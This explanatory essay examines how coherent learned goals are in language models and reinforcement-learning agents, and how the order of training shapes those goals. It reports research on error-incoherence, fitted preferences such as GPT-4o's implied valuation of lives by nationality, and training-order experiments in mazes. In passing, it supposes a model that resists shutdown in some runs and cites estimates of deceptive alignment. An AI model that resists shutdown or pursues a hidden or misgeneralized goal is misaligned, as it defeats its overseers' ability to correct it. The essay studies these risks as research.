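A mouse that seeks cheese under a green lamp and the corner under a red one has a definite goal under each lamp. If a mouse instead behaves differently in two identical mazes under the same lamp, it may be pursuing a goal unreliably, or it may have no stable goal, in which case the formal models have nothing to identify. *Coherence* is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes. Two prominent attempts to measure something like it in language models seem to conflict. One group reported that preferences grow more coherent as models get larger, and another that mistakes grow less coherent as models reason for longer.

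### Scores for outcomes

An agent that wavers may still have a goal. To allow for this, researchers give each outcome a numerical score and assume that the gap between two scores determines how often the agent picks one outcome over the other. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}},$$

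where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The logarithm of the odds equals the gap, so log-odds add along a chain of outcomes and the odds themselves multiply.

Suppose each food has a score, and the natural log of the odds that a mouse takes one food over another equals the difference between their scores. If the mouse takes cheese over a nut 73% of the time, and a nut over a seed 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in each case. It should then take cheese over a seed at odds of 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.3 to 1, which is about 88% of the time. If it does, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit all three results. If it takes cheese over a seed only 50% of the time, no scores fit, because that result requires cheese and seeds to have equal scores, while the other two put cheese two points higher. With equally many trials of each pair, the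 best-fitting scores are 0.31 apart and predict 58%, 58% and 65%, compared with the observed 73%, 73% and 50%.

The test gets harder to pass as the number of outcomes grows, because 24 outcomes form 276 pairs but have only 24 scores. Brown and Young's maze agents largely passed it. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. But predicting the more frequent choice is a laxer standard than matching percentages. If the scores predicted that a mouse would take cheese over a seed 88% of the time, and it did so only 60% of the time, the prediction would still count as correct.

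A failed test doesn't show that the agent chose at random. Imagine a mouse that never wavers but has a different ranking under each of four lamps:

| Lamp | Share of trials | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 50% | Cheese, nut, seed |
| Red | 23% | Nut, seed, cheese |
| Blue | 23% | Seed, cheese, nut |
| White | 4% | Seed, nut, cheese |

An observer who ignores the lamps sees the mouse take cheese over a nut 73% of the time, a nut over a seed 73% of the time, and cheese over a seed 50% of the time. No scores fit these figures, yet the mouse is perfectly predictable once the lamps are taken into account. Before concluding that an agent has no goal, the observer has to rule out that its choices depend on a context nobody recorded.

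### Mistakes that vary from run to run

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that people who fear misaligned AI tend to assume a superintelligence will pursue one goal with extreme consistency. He noted that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are instead a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested for such inconsistency by giving a model the same question at least 30 times and checking whether it went wrong in the same way each time.

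They split the error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Their measure, which the revised paper calls *error-incoherence*, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\left(\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i\right)},$$

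where the sums run over questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if the average answer is right and all of the error is scatter.

For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues measure distance in a way that compares logarithms of probabilities. They report that a version based on the Brier score, which uses squared differences, behaves similarly, and one can work it out by hand. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the rest. If $y$ is the right answer, $f$ the answer in one run and $\hat f$ the average over runs, then

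$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2=\|y-\hat f\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f-f\|^2,$$

with the squared bias first on the right-hand side and the variance second. Four imaginary models answer a question with four options as follows.

| How the model answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly among all four options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
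| Right 75% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Right 75% of the time, otherwise evenly among the three wrong options | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.83 |

In the third row, the average answer is (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0). It differs from the right answer by 0.25 in two places, so the squared bias is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2 and a quarter of the answers are wrong, so the total error is 0.5. The remaining 0.375 is variance.

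Calling this third model more incoherent than one that guesses blindly is odd, since it always makes the same kind of mistake. Suppose the question is whether it would accept being shut down, and the wrong option is to resist. If the model resists competently in one run out of four, its developers might reasonably worry that it is an agent that sometimes pursues a single wrong goal. The score can't distinguish such a model from one that knows the right answer and sometimes slips.

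A model that rarely makes mistakes has an error-incoherence close to 1, whether or not its mistakes have anything in common. If a model is wrong with probability $q$ and always in the same way, its error-incoherence is $1-q$. If it spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options, the value is $1-2q/3$. At an error rate of 1%, these are 0.990 and 0.993. Finding out whether the mistakes serve a single goal would require comparing wrong answers across questions and checking whether a run that starts towards the wrong goal keeps pursuing it.

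#### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included answering graduate-level science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software bugs, and answering questions on topics such as self-preservation. For the science and general-knowledge questions, each set of 30 runs consisted of three samples from each of ten prompts with different worked examples. They also asked the frontier models for a probability for each option, so that a model could express uncertainty without changing its answer between runs.

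In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on the questions that took longer reasoning or more actions. One commenter on a critique of the study considers this trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes and nobody expects them to produce more misalignment. But bias covers any mistake that a model repeats, including a misconception, so harder questions could easily have produced more bias. A higher error rate doesn't explain the rise either, because by the formulas above it lowers error-incoherence when the pattern of mistakes stays the same.

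In a second comparison, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length of reasoning. The longer and shorter runs were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer ones. This does not show that reasoning causes error-incoherence. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons for longer than usual when it has lost track of the problem.

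In the coding results, a software test that the agent's code passes with probability $p$ has squared bias $(1-p)^2$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is $p$. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the average pass rate, with each test weighted by how often the agent fails it. A high figure means that most failures occur on tests that the agent passes in other runs. In that case the agent can do the work but does it unreliably, which is little evidence of what it is trying to achieve. The same applies to the science questions, where a model may have the goal of answering correctly every time but succeed only sometimes.

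Averaging repeated answers reduces this kind of error. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias did not change. At that rate, averaging 32 answers from the third model in the table would cut its error-incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.09. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average over attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

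#### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, errors became less incoherent with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they stayed level or became more incoherent, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. The Gemma 3 models followed roughly the same pattern on general knowledge, and Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest questions. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the abstract's statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". The statement is technically true, but Gemma 3's errors became less incoherent with size in four of five groups of questions. The data support the claim about length much better than any general claim about size.

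The clearest trend with size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. According to the critique, the small networks' bias came from lack of ability, so it does not model a system with the wrong goal. In addition, every training example showed an optimiser heading for the true minimum, with no proxy for the networks to learn instead. The experiment could therefore show that networks follow an unambiguous goal imperfectly, but not which goal they learn from ambiguous examples.

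The study also includes Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. However, the instructions for ranking coherence mixed several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on the critique notes that a thermostat is more coherent than Google by the first criterion, which shows only that capable entities pursue more complicated things.

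In reply to the critique, one of the researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also mentioned a separate property that the team had not studied, which is whether errors within a single run are consistent with one another. An agent that picked a wrong goal at random at the start of each run and pursued it to the end would make consistent errors within each run but inconsistent errors between runs. One commenter doubts that such an agent could be stable, because an agent that loses track of what it was doing yesterday may pick a different goal today. Within a single long task, though, its record of earlier actions might keep it pursuing the first goal, much as inherited drift persisted in the investment funds that Menon and colleagues studied.

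### Preferences that grow more consistent

*Utility Engineering* seems to point the other way. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They then fitted scores to the answers. In their version, the score of an outcome is drawn afresh each time from a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. If $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, the formula becomes

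$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

If all spreads are equal, two preferences of 73% imply a third of about 89%, almost the same as before. Giving each outcome its own spread makes the test easier to pass. With only three outcomes, separate spreads can fit any third figure above 73%, but not 50%. With hundreds of outcomes, the extra freedom matters less because each spread has to fit many comparisons.

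Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fitted expected-utility theory better. The probability that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random preferences. Larger models' scores for lotteries were also closer to the average score of the possible prizes, as the theory requires. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the scores from the models' internal activity with a linear probe, more accurately for larger models.

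The scores implied some preferences that no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's, for example, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and already influence the models' behaviour.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. The mouse prefers cheese to a nut 73% of the time, a nut to a seed 73% of the time, and cheese to a seed 88% of the time, so it passes the score test perfectly. But if cheese counts as the right answer in the first choice, the mouse is wrong 27% of the time and its error-incoherence is 0.73. Mazeika and colleagues combine repeated answers to the same question into a percentage before fitting the scores, so the variation that Hägele and colleagues count becomes part of that percentage.

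#### When the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the results, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. This is sensible if order is a nuisance, but it can make one kind of inconsistency look like indifference. A model that always answered "A" would come out at 50% on every pair, and giving every option the same score would fit those results exactly. Their separate measure of decisiveness would expose such a model, and larger models were more decisive, so the finding probably survives. The combined results still don't show how far the layout of a question sways a particular answer.

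Changing the kind of question may matter more. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues observe that GPT-4o may deny valuing one nationality above another if asked outright. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of asking a model to estimate how much a person would pay for things. If the model says that someone would pay $10 for a mug and $4 for a pen, it should also say that they would pay $6 to exchange the pen for the mug. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. They studied a model's estimates of another person's preferences, so their result doesn't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, but it does show that a good fit to one kind of question may not carry over to another.

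*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) poses a stronger challenge by testing whether models' stated preferences affect their conduct. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Each model wrote once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models judged the pairs without knowing which was which.

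Across 8,400 pairs, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman tried three other changes to the prompt:

- A plea to work hard made the work better, and it won 76.8% of the time.
- Telling the model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%.
- A plainly harmful cause made the work worse than a prompt with no sponsor, and it won only 40.5% of the time.

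The judges could therefore detect differences in quality, and the models could produce them. The result for the harmful cause shows that the consequence of winning can affect the work. The model's own ranking had no detectable effect. The ranking may still guide other kinds of behaviour, because writing quality is only one place for a preference to show. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences did predict donation advice and refusals, with mixed or no effects on task performance. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than stated preferences did.

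The scores in *Utility Engineering* therefore describe a behavioural goal for answering questions about preferences, but there is only weak evidence that the same goal governs other work.

### Does incoherence leave nothing to identify?

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and will not reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. If they are right, the question of which goal a network has learned may have no answer, and researchers trying to answer it may be preparing for the wrong problem.

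They also offer a theoretical reason. A language model that produces text or takes actions is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next, and systems that optimise one fixed quantity are a vanishingly small fraction of all dynamical systems. The critique includes a reply by the language model Claude, which points out that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, and that training is directed and doesn't pick systems at random. This refutes the argument from rarity but leaves open whether training makes a network reliable faster than it gives the network the intended goal.

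Variable behaviour does not imply the absence of a goal. The mouse that takes cheese over a nut 73% of the time, and whose other choices fit the scores, has an identifiable goal. Its variation even gives an observer more information. If a mouse always took cheese over a nut and a nut over a seed, an observer could learn only the order of the three. From the varying choices, an observer can also learn that the gap in score between cheese and nut equals the gap between nut and seed. This inference assumes that the noise follows the formula. That is an assumption about the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot settle such assumptions.

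If the 50% result persists after the observer has accounted for the context, the mouse's choices don't fit a single ranking with noise around it. The observer can't summarise them that way, but can still predict that the mouse will usually choose cheese over a nut and a nut over a seed. A claim about the mouse's goal that covers only these pairs would be true.

The evidence for variable mistakes also doesn't count against goal misgeneralization, because it comes from the wrong situations. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, for which they believe the training objective was close to the intended one. They warn that a badly specified objective could cause most of the error as models improve. But goal misgeneralization can happen even when the objective is well specified, if the situation is unfamiliar. The CoinRun agent, which one commenter on the critique cites, ignored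 the coin so reliably that its errors would have counted almost entirely as bias.

Another commenter asks how agents could be getting less coherent while completing longer and longer tasks. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can grow while the total error shrinks. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs. If its error rate falls from 25% to 1%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.75 to 0.99, while its variance falls from 0.375 to about 0.02. This change does not make the model worse at pursuing a goal.

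A system with no stable goal could still do harm, and the formal models would be of little use in predicting which harm. The exception is again the second minimax-regret theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which doesn't assume that the policy has a goal.

### Is approximate coherence enough?

Defenders of the formal models can reply that no model fits exactly, and that an agent that mostly pursues one goal is close enough. This is correct for the theorem about rare distinguishing levels. Suppose that missing the cheese reduces the return from 1 to 0, and that training accepts any policy within 2% of the best average return. One mouse always goes to the corner. Another chooses at random at the start of each run, going to the corner with a probability of one in four and to the cheese otherwise.

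If the cheese is away from the corner in a share $\alpha$ of training levels, the first mouse loses $\alpha$ on average and the second, inconsistent mouse loses $\alpha/4$. The first exceeds the tolerance of 0.02 once $\alpha$ passes 2%, and the second once $\alpha$ passes 8%. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment levels, the first mouse loses 0.9 on average and the second 0.225. So the theorem's warning doesn't require the agent to be perfectly coherent, and inconsistency makes a proxy less damaging but harder to remove.

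When no training level separates the two goals, an agent that wavers between them loses no reward. A mouse that wavers between the cheese and the corner is exactly optimal in every maze with the cheese in the corner, so the lemma of Friedl and colleagues covers it too.

Identifying which goal an agent has is harder than bounding its losses. Even a cycle rate of 1% means about 207,000 cycles among 500 outcomes, which form about 20.7 million triples. The average rate doesn't show whether these cycles are scattered among outcomes that the model barely distinguishes or concentrated on a few that matter.

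Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an agent has the intended goal or a proxy, because the two goals agree almost everywhere. Suppose they rank 98% of pairs of outcomes alike. Scores that predict 94% of the agent's choices could still be wrong about every pair on which the goals differ, and an agent with either goal could produce that figure. To find out which goal the agent has, an observer should test it on the remaining 2% of pairs, repeating each one often enough to tell a steady preference from random choice.

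## How the order of training changes the learned goal

Suppose one developer trains a mouse first in mazes with the cheese in the corner and then in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, while another developer uses the same mazes in the opposite order. In the formal models, training may return any policy that scores well enough, so the set of possible results is the same for both developers. The order may matter for real networks, because what a network learns first can affect what it learns next.

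*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines *path dependence* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. Path dependence is easy to confuse with variation between random seeds and with ambiguity in the training data.

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees examples. Researchers measure variation between seeds by repeating a run with only the seed changed. Hebbar and Hubinger count this variation as one of several kinds of path dependence, and they allow that one kind could occur without another. For example, every seed might produce a cheese-seeker, while swapping the order of the two kinds of maze might produce a corner-seeker every time.

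Ambiguity is a property of the training data, and data can be ambiguous without the order of training affecting the learned goal. If the cheese is always in the corner, the data fit both seeking cheese and seeking corners, but a learner with a strong preference for corners would still learn to seek corners in every run, whatever the order of the mazes. Path dependence does require some ambiguity, because if the training data determined what to do in every situation and the network learned all of it, its training history could not affect its behaviour.

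*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists several ways that earlier training can affect later training: through the optimiser's running averages of past updates, the procedure that chooses the next examples, and the path the parameters have taken. It adds that there is no agreed test for telling which of these caused a given effect.

### Why high and low path dependence need different theories

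If path dependence is low, a researcher can predict the outcome of training by comparing finished solutions, without knowing what the network learned first. They list the solutions that fit the data, weight each one by a fixed rule, and expect training to find the one with the most weight. One such rule, the circuit prior, favours the solution with the fewest components and connections. Singular learning theory also assigns weights to solutions.

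If path dependence is high, predicting the learned goal requires working out what the network learns in the first tenth of training, what it learns in the next tenth given what it already has, and so on to the end. For example, a mouse that learns early to run to the corner collects the reward in nearly every maze, which leaves few errors for training to correct by building a cheese detector.

Hebbar and Hubinger also describe a case in which two runs settle into different solutions and look stable for most of training, until a more powerful component appears late in both and replaces those solutions. Path dependence is low in this case, although a test halfway through would have suggested that it was high.

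If path dependence is high, a half-trained model's goal is good evidence about the finished model's goal, and a small early correction may last. But two laboratories with slightly different procedures could get different goals from the same data. If path dependence is low, the laboratories can expect similar results, but early tests are less informative and early corrections are less likely to last. Hubinger thought there was too little evidence to choose between these two possibilities, and in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he estimated the risk of deception separately under each.

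There may be no general answer. Robert Kirk argues in the comments on the post that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others are not, and Hubinger agrees. Kirk adds that low path dependence is hard to establish, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically every input.

### Typical runs and deliberate nudges

One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post would bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another commenter replies with an experiment on a small network, 500 neurons wide, that learns to separate two classes of points. The network learns a different boundary between the classes when it is trained with a penalty on the total size of its parameters than when it is trained without one. Applying the penalty for only about the first 100 steps produces a third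 boundary, which lasts for at least 5,000 further steps without the penalty.

Training can give the same result across repeated runs and still be sensitive to interventions. Suppose only one random start in $10^{15}$ leads to some unusual solution. Nobody would find it by repeating the run. But selecting one possibility in $10^{15}$ takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices, since $2^{50}$ is roughly $10^{15}$, and a simple change to the first 100 training steps can easily supply that much selection.

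The first commenter's side accepts this but declines to call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters across the runs that the training process would normally produce. The two sides therefore disagree about which changes to count. Counting only the variation among normal runs is enough to predict what one fixed recipe will do. But developers often change the recipe on purpose, by adding a stage or moving one earlier, and a theory that fits ordinary runs perfectly could be wrong about those changes. Anyone making a claim about path dependence should therefore state which changes it covers.

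### Goals learned in sequence

Brown and Young ran the fullest test of deliberate changes to the order of training. They used PPO to train agents on images of 8-by-8 mazes. Each maze contained one rewarded object, and the agent earned +1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. The 12 kinds of object were crosses, diamonds, plusses and rings in black, red or blue.

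Brown and Young trained 12 one-stage agents, one on each kind of object, for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a *distractor*, an unrewarded object of another kind, bringing the total to 298.

In the tests, each agent met two objects at once. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. No agent had to choose between two rewarded objects during training, so the choices need not have fit a single ranking.

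The agents' histories showed up in their preferences in several ways.

- *Some features mattered more than others.* An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and cared little for diamonds. Across the one-stage agents, the cross had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, the weakest.
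- *Early goals persisted.* An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. To check this across all the agents, Brown and Young compared pipelines that were identical except for one feature of the first goal. The feature kept a much higher score in the agents that had once pursued it.
- *Early goals could block later ones.* An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. The second stage had mainly strengthened its preference for red.

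Learning curves fit this last pattern. Many agents did badly when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some never did badly, because the new goal shared a feature they already pursued. An agent that goes to anything red already earns most of the reward for reaching red crosses, so it learns little about crosses.

Brown and Young found that reversing the order of two training stages could significantly change the final preferences when the two goals shared a feature. The network often ended up valuing the cross much less if it appeared only in the second goal. When the goals shared nothing, they found no strong effect of order.

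Brown and Young trained only one agent per pipeline, so the difference between any one pipeline and its reverse could be due to the random seed. The averages over many pipelines are more reliable, and Brown and Young argue that the many permutations of colour and shape partly substitute for repeated seeds. But their results can't show how large the effect of order is compared with the variation between runs of the same pipeline.

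### A rule for predicting the result

Brown and Young also built a model, *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates training on those.

In the simplest version, each feature has a weight, and the value $v$ of an object is the sum of the weights of its features. If $w$ is the list of weights, and $\phi$ is a list with a 1 for each feature of the object and a 0 for every other feature, then $v=\phi\cdot w$. The simulated agent goes to the goal object, rather than nowhere, with probability

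$$p=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}.$$

Training increases $p$, but real agents never become perfectly reliable, so the model adds a bonus for remaining a little uncertain. The quantity it maximises is

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

where $h$ is largest when $p$ is one half and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. To see where this leads, differentiate $J$ with respect to $p$. The result is $1+\tau\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, and since $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}=-v$, this equals $1-\tau v$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $v$ is $p(1-p)$, and the gradient of $v$ with respect to the weights is $\phi$. Multiplying the three gives

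$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,\phi.$$

Because $p(1-p)$ is always positive, training raises the goal's value while it is below $1/\tau$, lowers it while it is above, and stops when $v=1/\tau$. Every change is also a multiple of $\phi$, so training on a goal alters only the weights of that goal's own features, all by the same amount. The final weights must therefore be $w+a\phi$ for some number $a$, and solving $\phi\cdot(w+a\phi)=1/\tau$ for $a$ gives

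$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot w}{\phi\cdot\phi}\,\phi.$$

Training divides the difference between the goal's target value and its current value among the goal's features. This moves the weights to the nearest point where the goal has the target value, which is called a projection. A second stage of training starts from the weights that the first stage produced and projects them again.

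#### Red cross and red ring

Suppose all weights start at 0 and the target value is 1. An agent trains on red crosses first. The red cross has a value of 0, so the shortfall is 1, and red and cross each gain 0.5. The agent then trains on red rings. The red ring already has a value of 0.5 from the weight on red, so the shortfall is only 0.5, and red and ring each gain 0.25. The final weights are 0.75 for red, 0.5 for cross and 0.25 for ring.

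| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

In the second row, an early goal both persists and blocks a later one. The second stage does not change the weight the cross gained in the first. Red has more weight than either goal alone would have given it, and the ring has half as much as it would have had without the first stage. The agent would choose the red cross over the red ring 56% of the time, although it pursued the red ring most recently.

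Reversing the stages swaps the weights of the cross and the ring. If the first goal had been a blue cross, the two goals would have shared no feature, the shortfall in each stage would have been 1, and all four features would have ended at 0.5 in either order. The rule therefore produces order effects only when the goals share a feature.

Treating features equally is a simplification. Brown and Young's full model multiplies the weights by a table of numbers, fitted to the agents' choices, that lets some features be learned faster and lets training on one feature carry over to another. In the fitted table, training on a red cross with no earlier training puts about two-thirds of the value on the cross, and training on a black cross puts about 87% there. Rerunning the example with these numbers leaves the cross at about 0.55 if it comes first and 0.33 if it comes second, so the simple calculation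 estimates the size of the effect fairly well. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, which makes the real target value about 1.43. The full model also takes only 100 simulated steps in each stage, so the projection only approximates it.

### A model that ignores order does nearly as well

Brown and Young compared their model with alternatives, including one that trains on all the stages at once, regardless of order, and another that uses only the last stage. Their main measure is a loss that is zero when the predicted frequencies exactly match the observed ones.

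| How the model treats training history | Loss, all agents | Predicts the more frequent choice | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages in their actual order | 0.1513 | 87.71% | 0.1851 |
| All stages at once | 0.1534 | 87.10% | 0.2018 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 77.28% | 0.2644 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.3679 | – | 0.3776 |

The lowest loss that any model that adds up feature values could reach on these agents is 0.1247. The ordered model closes 89% of the gap between random guessing and that minimum, the model that ignores order closes 88%, and the last-stage model closes 67%. Knowing an agent's earlier goals therefore helps a great deal in predicting its preferences, but knowing which goal came first adds almost nothing.

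The worked example helps to explain why. Training on both goals at once would bring both objects to a value of 1, with weights of two-thirds for red and one-third each for cross and ring. A model that ignores order would therefore predict that an agent chooses evenly between a blue cross and a blue ring, while the ordered model predicts that it chooses the cross 56% of the time. This difference of six percentage points has little effect on the average loss. Also, only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that shared exactly one feature, and the simple rule predicts no order effect for the rest.

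Order mattered more in the hardest test, where Brown and Young fitted the models only to one-stage agents and used them to predict two-stage agents. The ordered model's loss was about 8% lower. They also suggest that their model may not fully capture order effects. A model that represents order poorly would improve little from including it, even if the true effect were large, so the near-tie is weaker evidence against path dependence than it seems.

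This still counts in favour of the formal models, which also ignore the order of training. For these agents, ignoring the order introduces little error as long as the training distribution includes every stage. A formal analysis of only the final stage would be badly wrong, because it would treat the preference for blue diamonds as irrelevant to an agent last trained on red crosses. That preference is consistent with the final stage, but the analysis would give no reason to expect it over any other consistent goal.

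#### Whether later training erases the difference

Further training on both goals would remove the order effect in the worked example. If the agent that learned red crosses and then red rings kept alternating between the two, the gap between the current goal's value and its target would halve at each new stage. The weights would settle at two-thirds, one-third and one-third, whichever goal came first.

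Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether the effect of training order disappears in real networks once they train on the same data. Pairs of small image classifiers started with identical parameters. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same examples of all ten digits, in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but at that point they still gave different answers to about 3.1% of the images. In a longer run with five pairs, the figure was still 2.9% after 50,000 updates.

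Each network was wrong about 1.5% of the time, so a disagreement of 3% is close to the most their errors could produce. The two networks in a pair therefore seem to have made mostly different mistakes. Mutlu also found that their internal activity differed, and the measured difference did not shrink over the 50,000 updates. But a new classifier could identify the correct digit almost equally well from either network when trained on 500 labelled examples of each digit.

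The experiments used one simple dataset, and two networks that differed only in the order of individual examples might also have disagreed on some images. Comparing two such networks would show how much of the 3% comes from the order of the tasks. A conference talk by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, *Same features, different encodings*, gives a more reassuring result on three simple tasks. Their networks learned the same features whether they improved steadily or generalised only after a long delay, although the encodings differed in efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

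### When the agent makes its own training data

In Brown and Young's study, the experimenters chose which objects each agent would encounter. In much of reinforcement learning, what an agent encounters depends partly on its own behaviour, so an early habit can determine what evidence it ever receives about its goal.

A hypothetical maze begins at a fork. The left passage leads to a corner that always contains cheese, and the right passage leads to a room where the cheese is never in the corner. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 on either side. At first, two mice choose a passage at random. One has already formed a habit of running to cheese, and the other a habit of running to corners.

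The first mouse earns 1 on both sides, so training does not push it to change. The second earns 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so training makes it go left more often. Suppose its probability of going right halves after every 100 runs. It enters the right-hand room about 50 times in the first 100 runs, 25 in the next 100 and 12.5 in the 100 after that. The total never exceeds 100, however long training continues. If the mouse needs 300 visits to replace its habit of running to corners, it will keep that habit.

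Both mice end up with nearly perfect scores, but if a developer later puts them straight into a right-hand room, only one finds the cheese. The right-hand room is a distinguishing situation, and the second mouse learned to avoid it because the wrong goal failed there.

The formal models permit this outcome, since a corner-seeker that always turns left loses no reward in the training maze. They can't predict which of the two mice training will produce, because that depends on a habit from the first few runs. They also suggest a remedy, which is to train with an adversary that looks for high regret, as in the worst-case training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. If the developer let it choose the starting square, the adversary could start the second mouse in the right-hand room until the mouse learned to find the cheese. The tree-chopping agent of Shah and colleagues shows the same feedback between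 behavior and training without a fork, since it cleared the forests it was learning from.

One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expects this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems, and expects much less path dependence from learning to predict text, because the text stays the same whatever the model does. Developers of language models now routinely use both supervised fine-tuning, which uses fixed examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers. Swapping their order would also change the training data.

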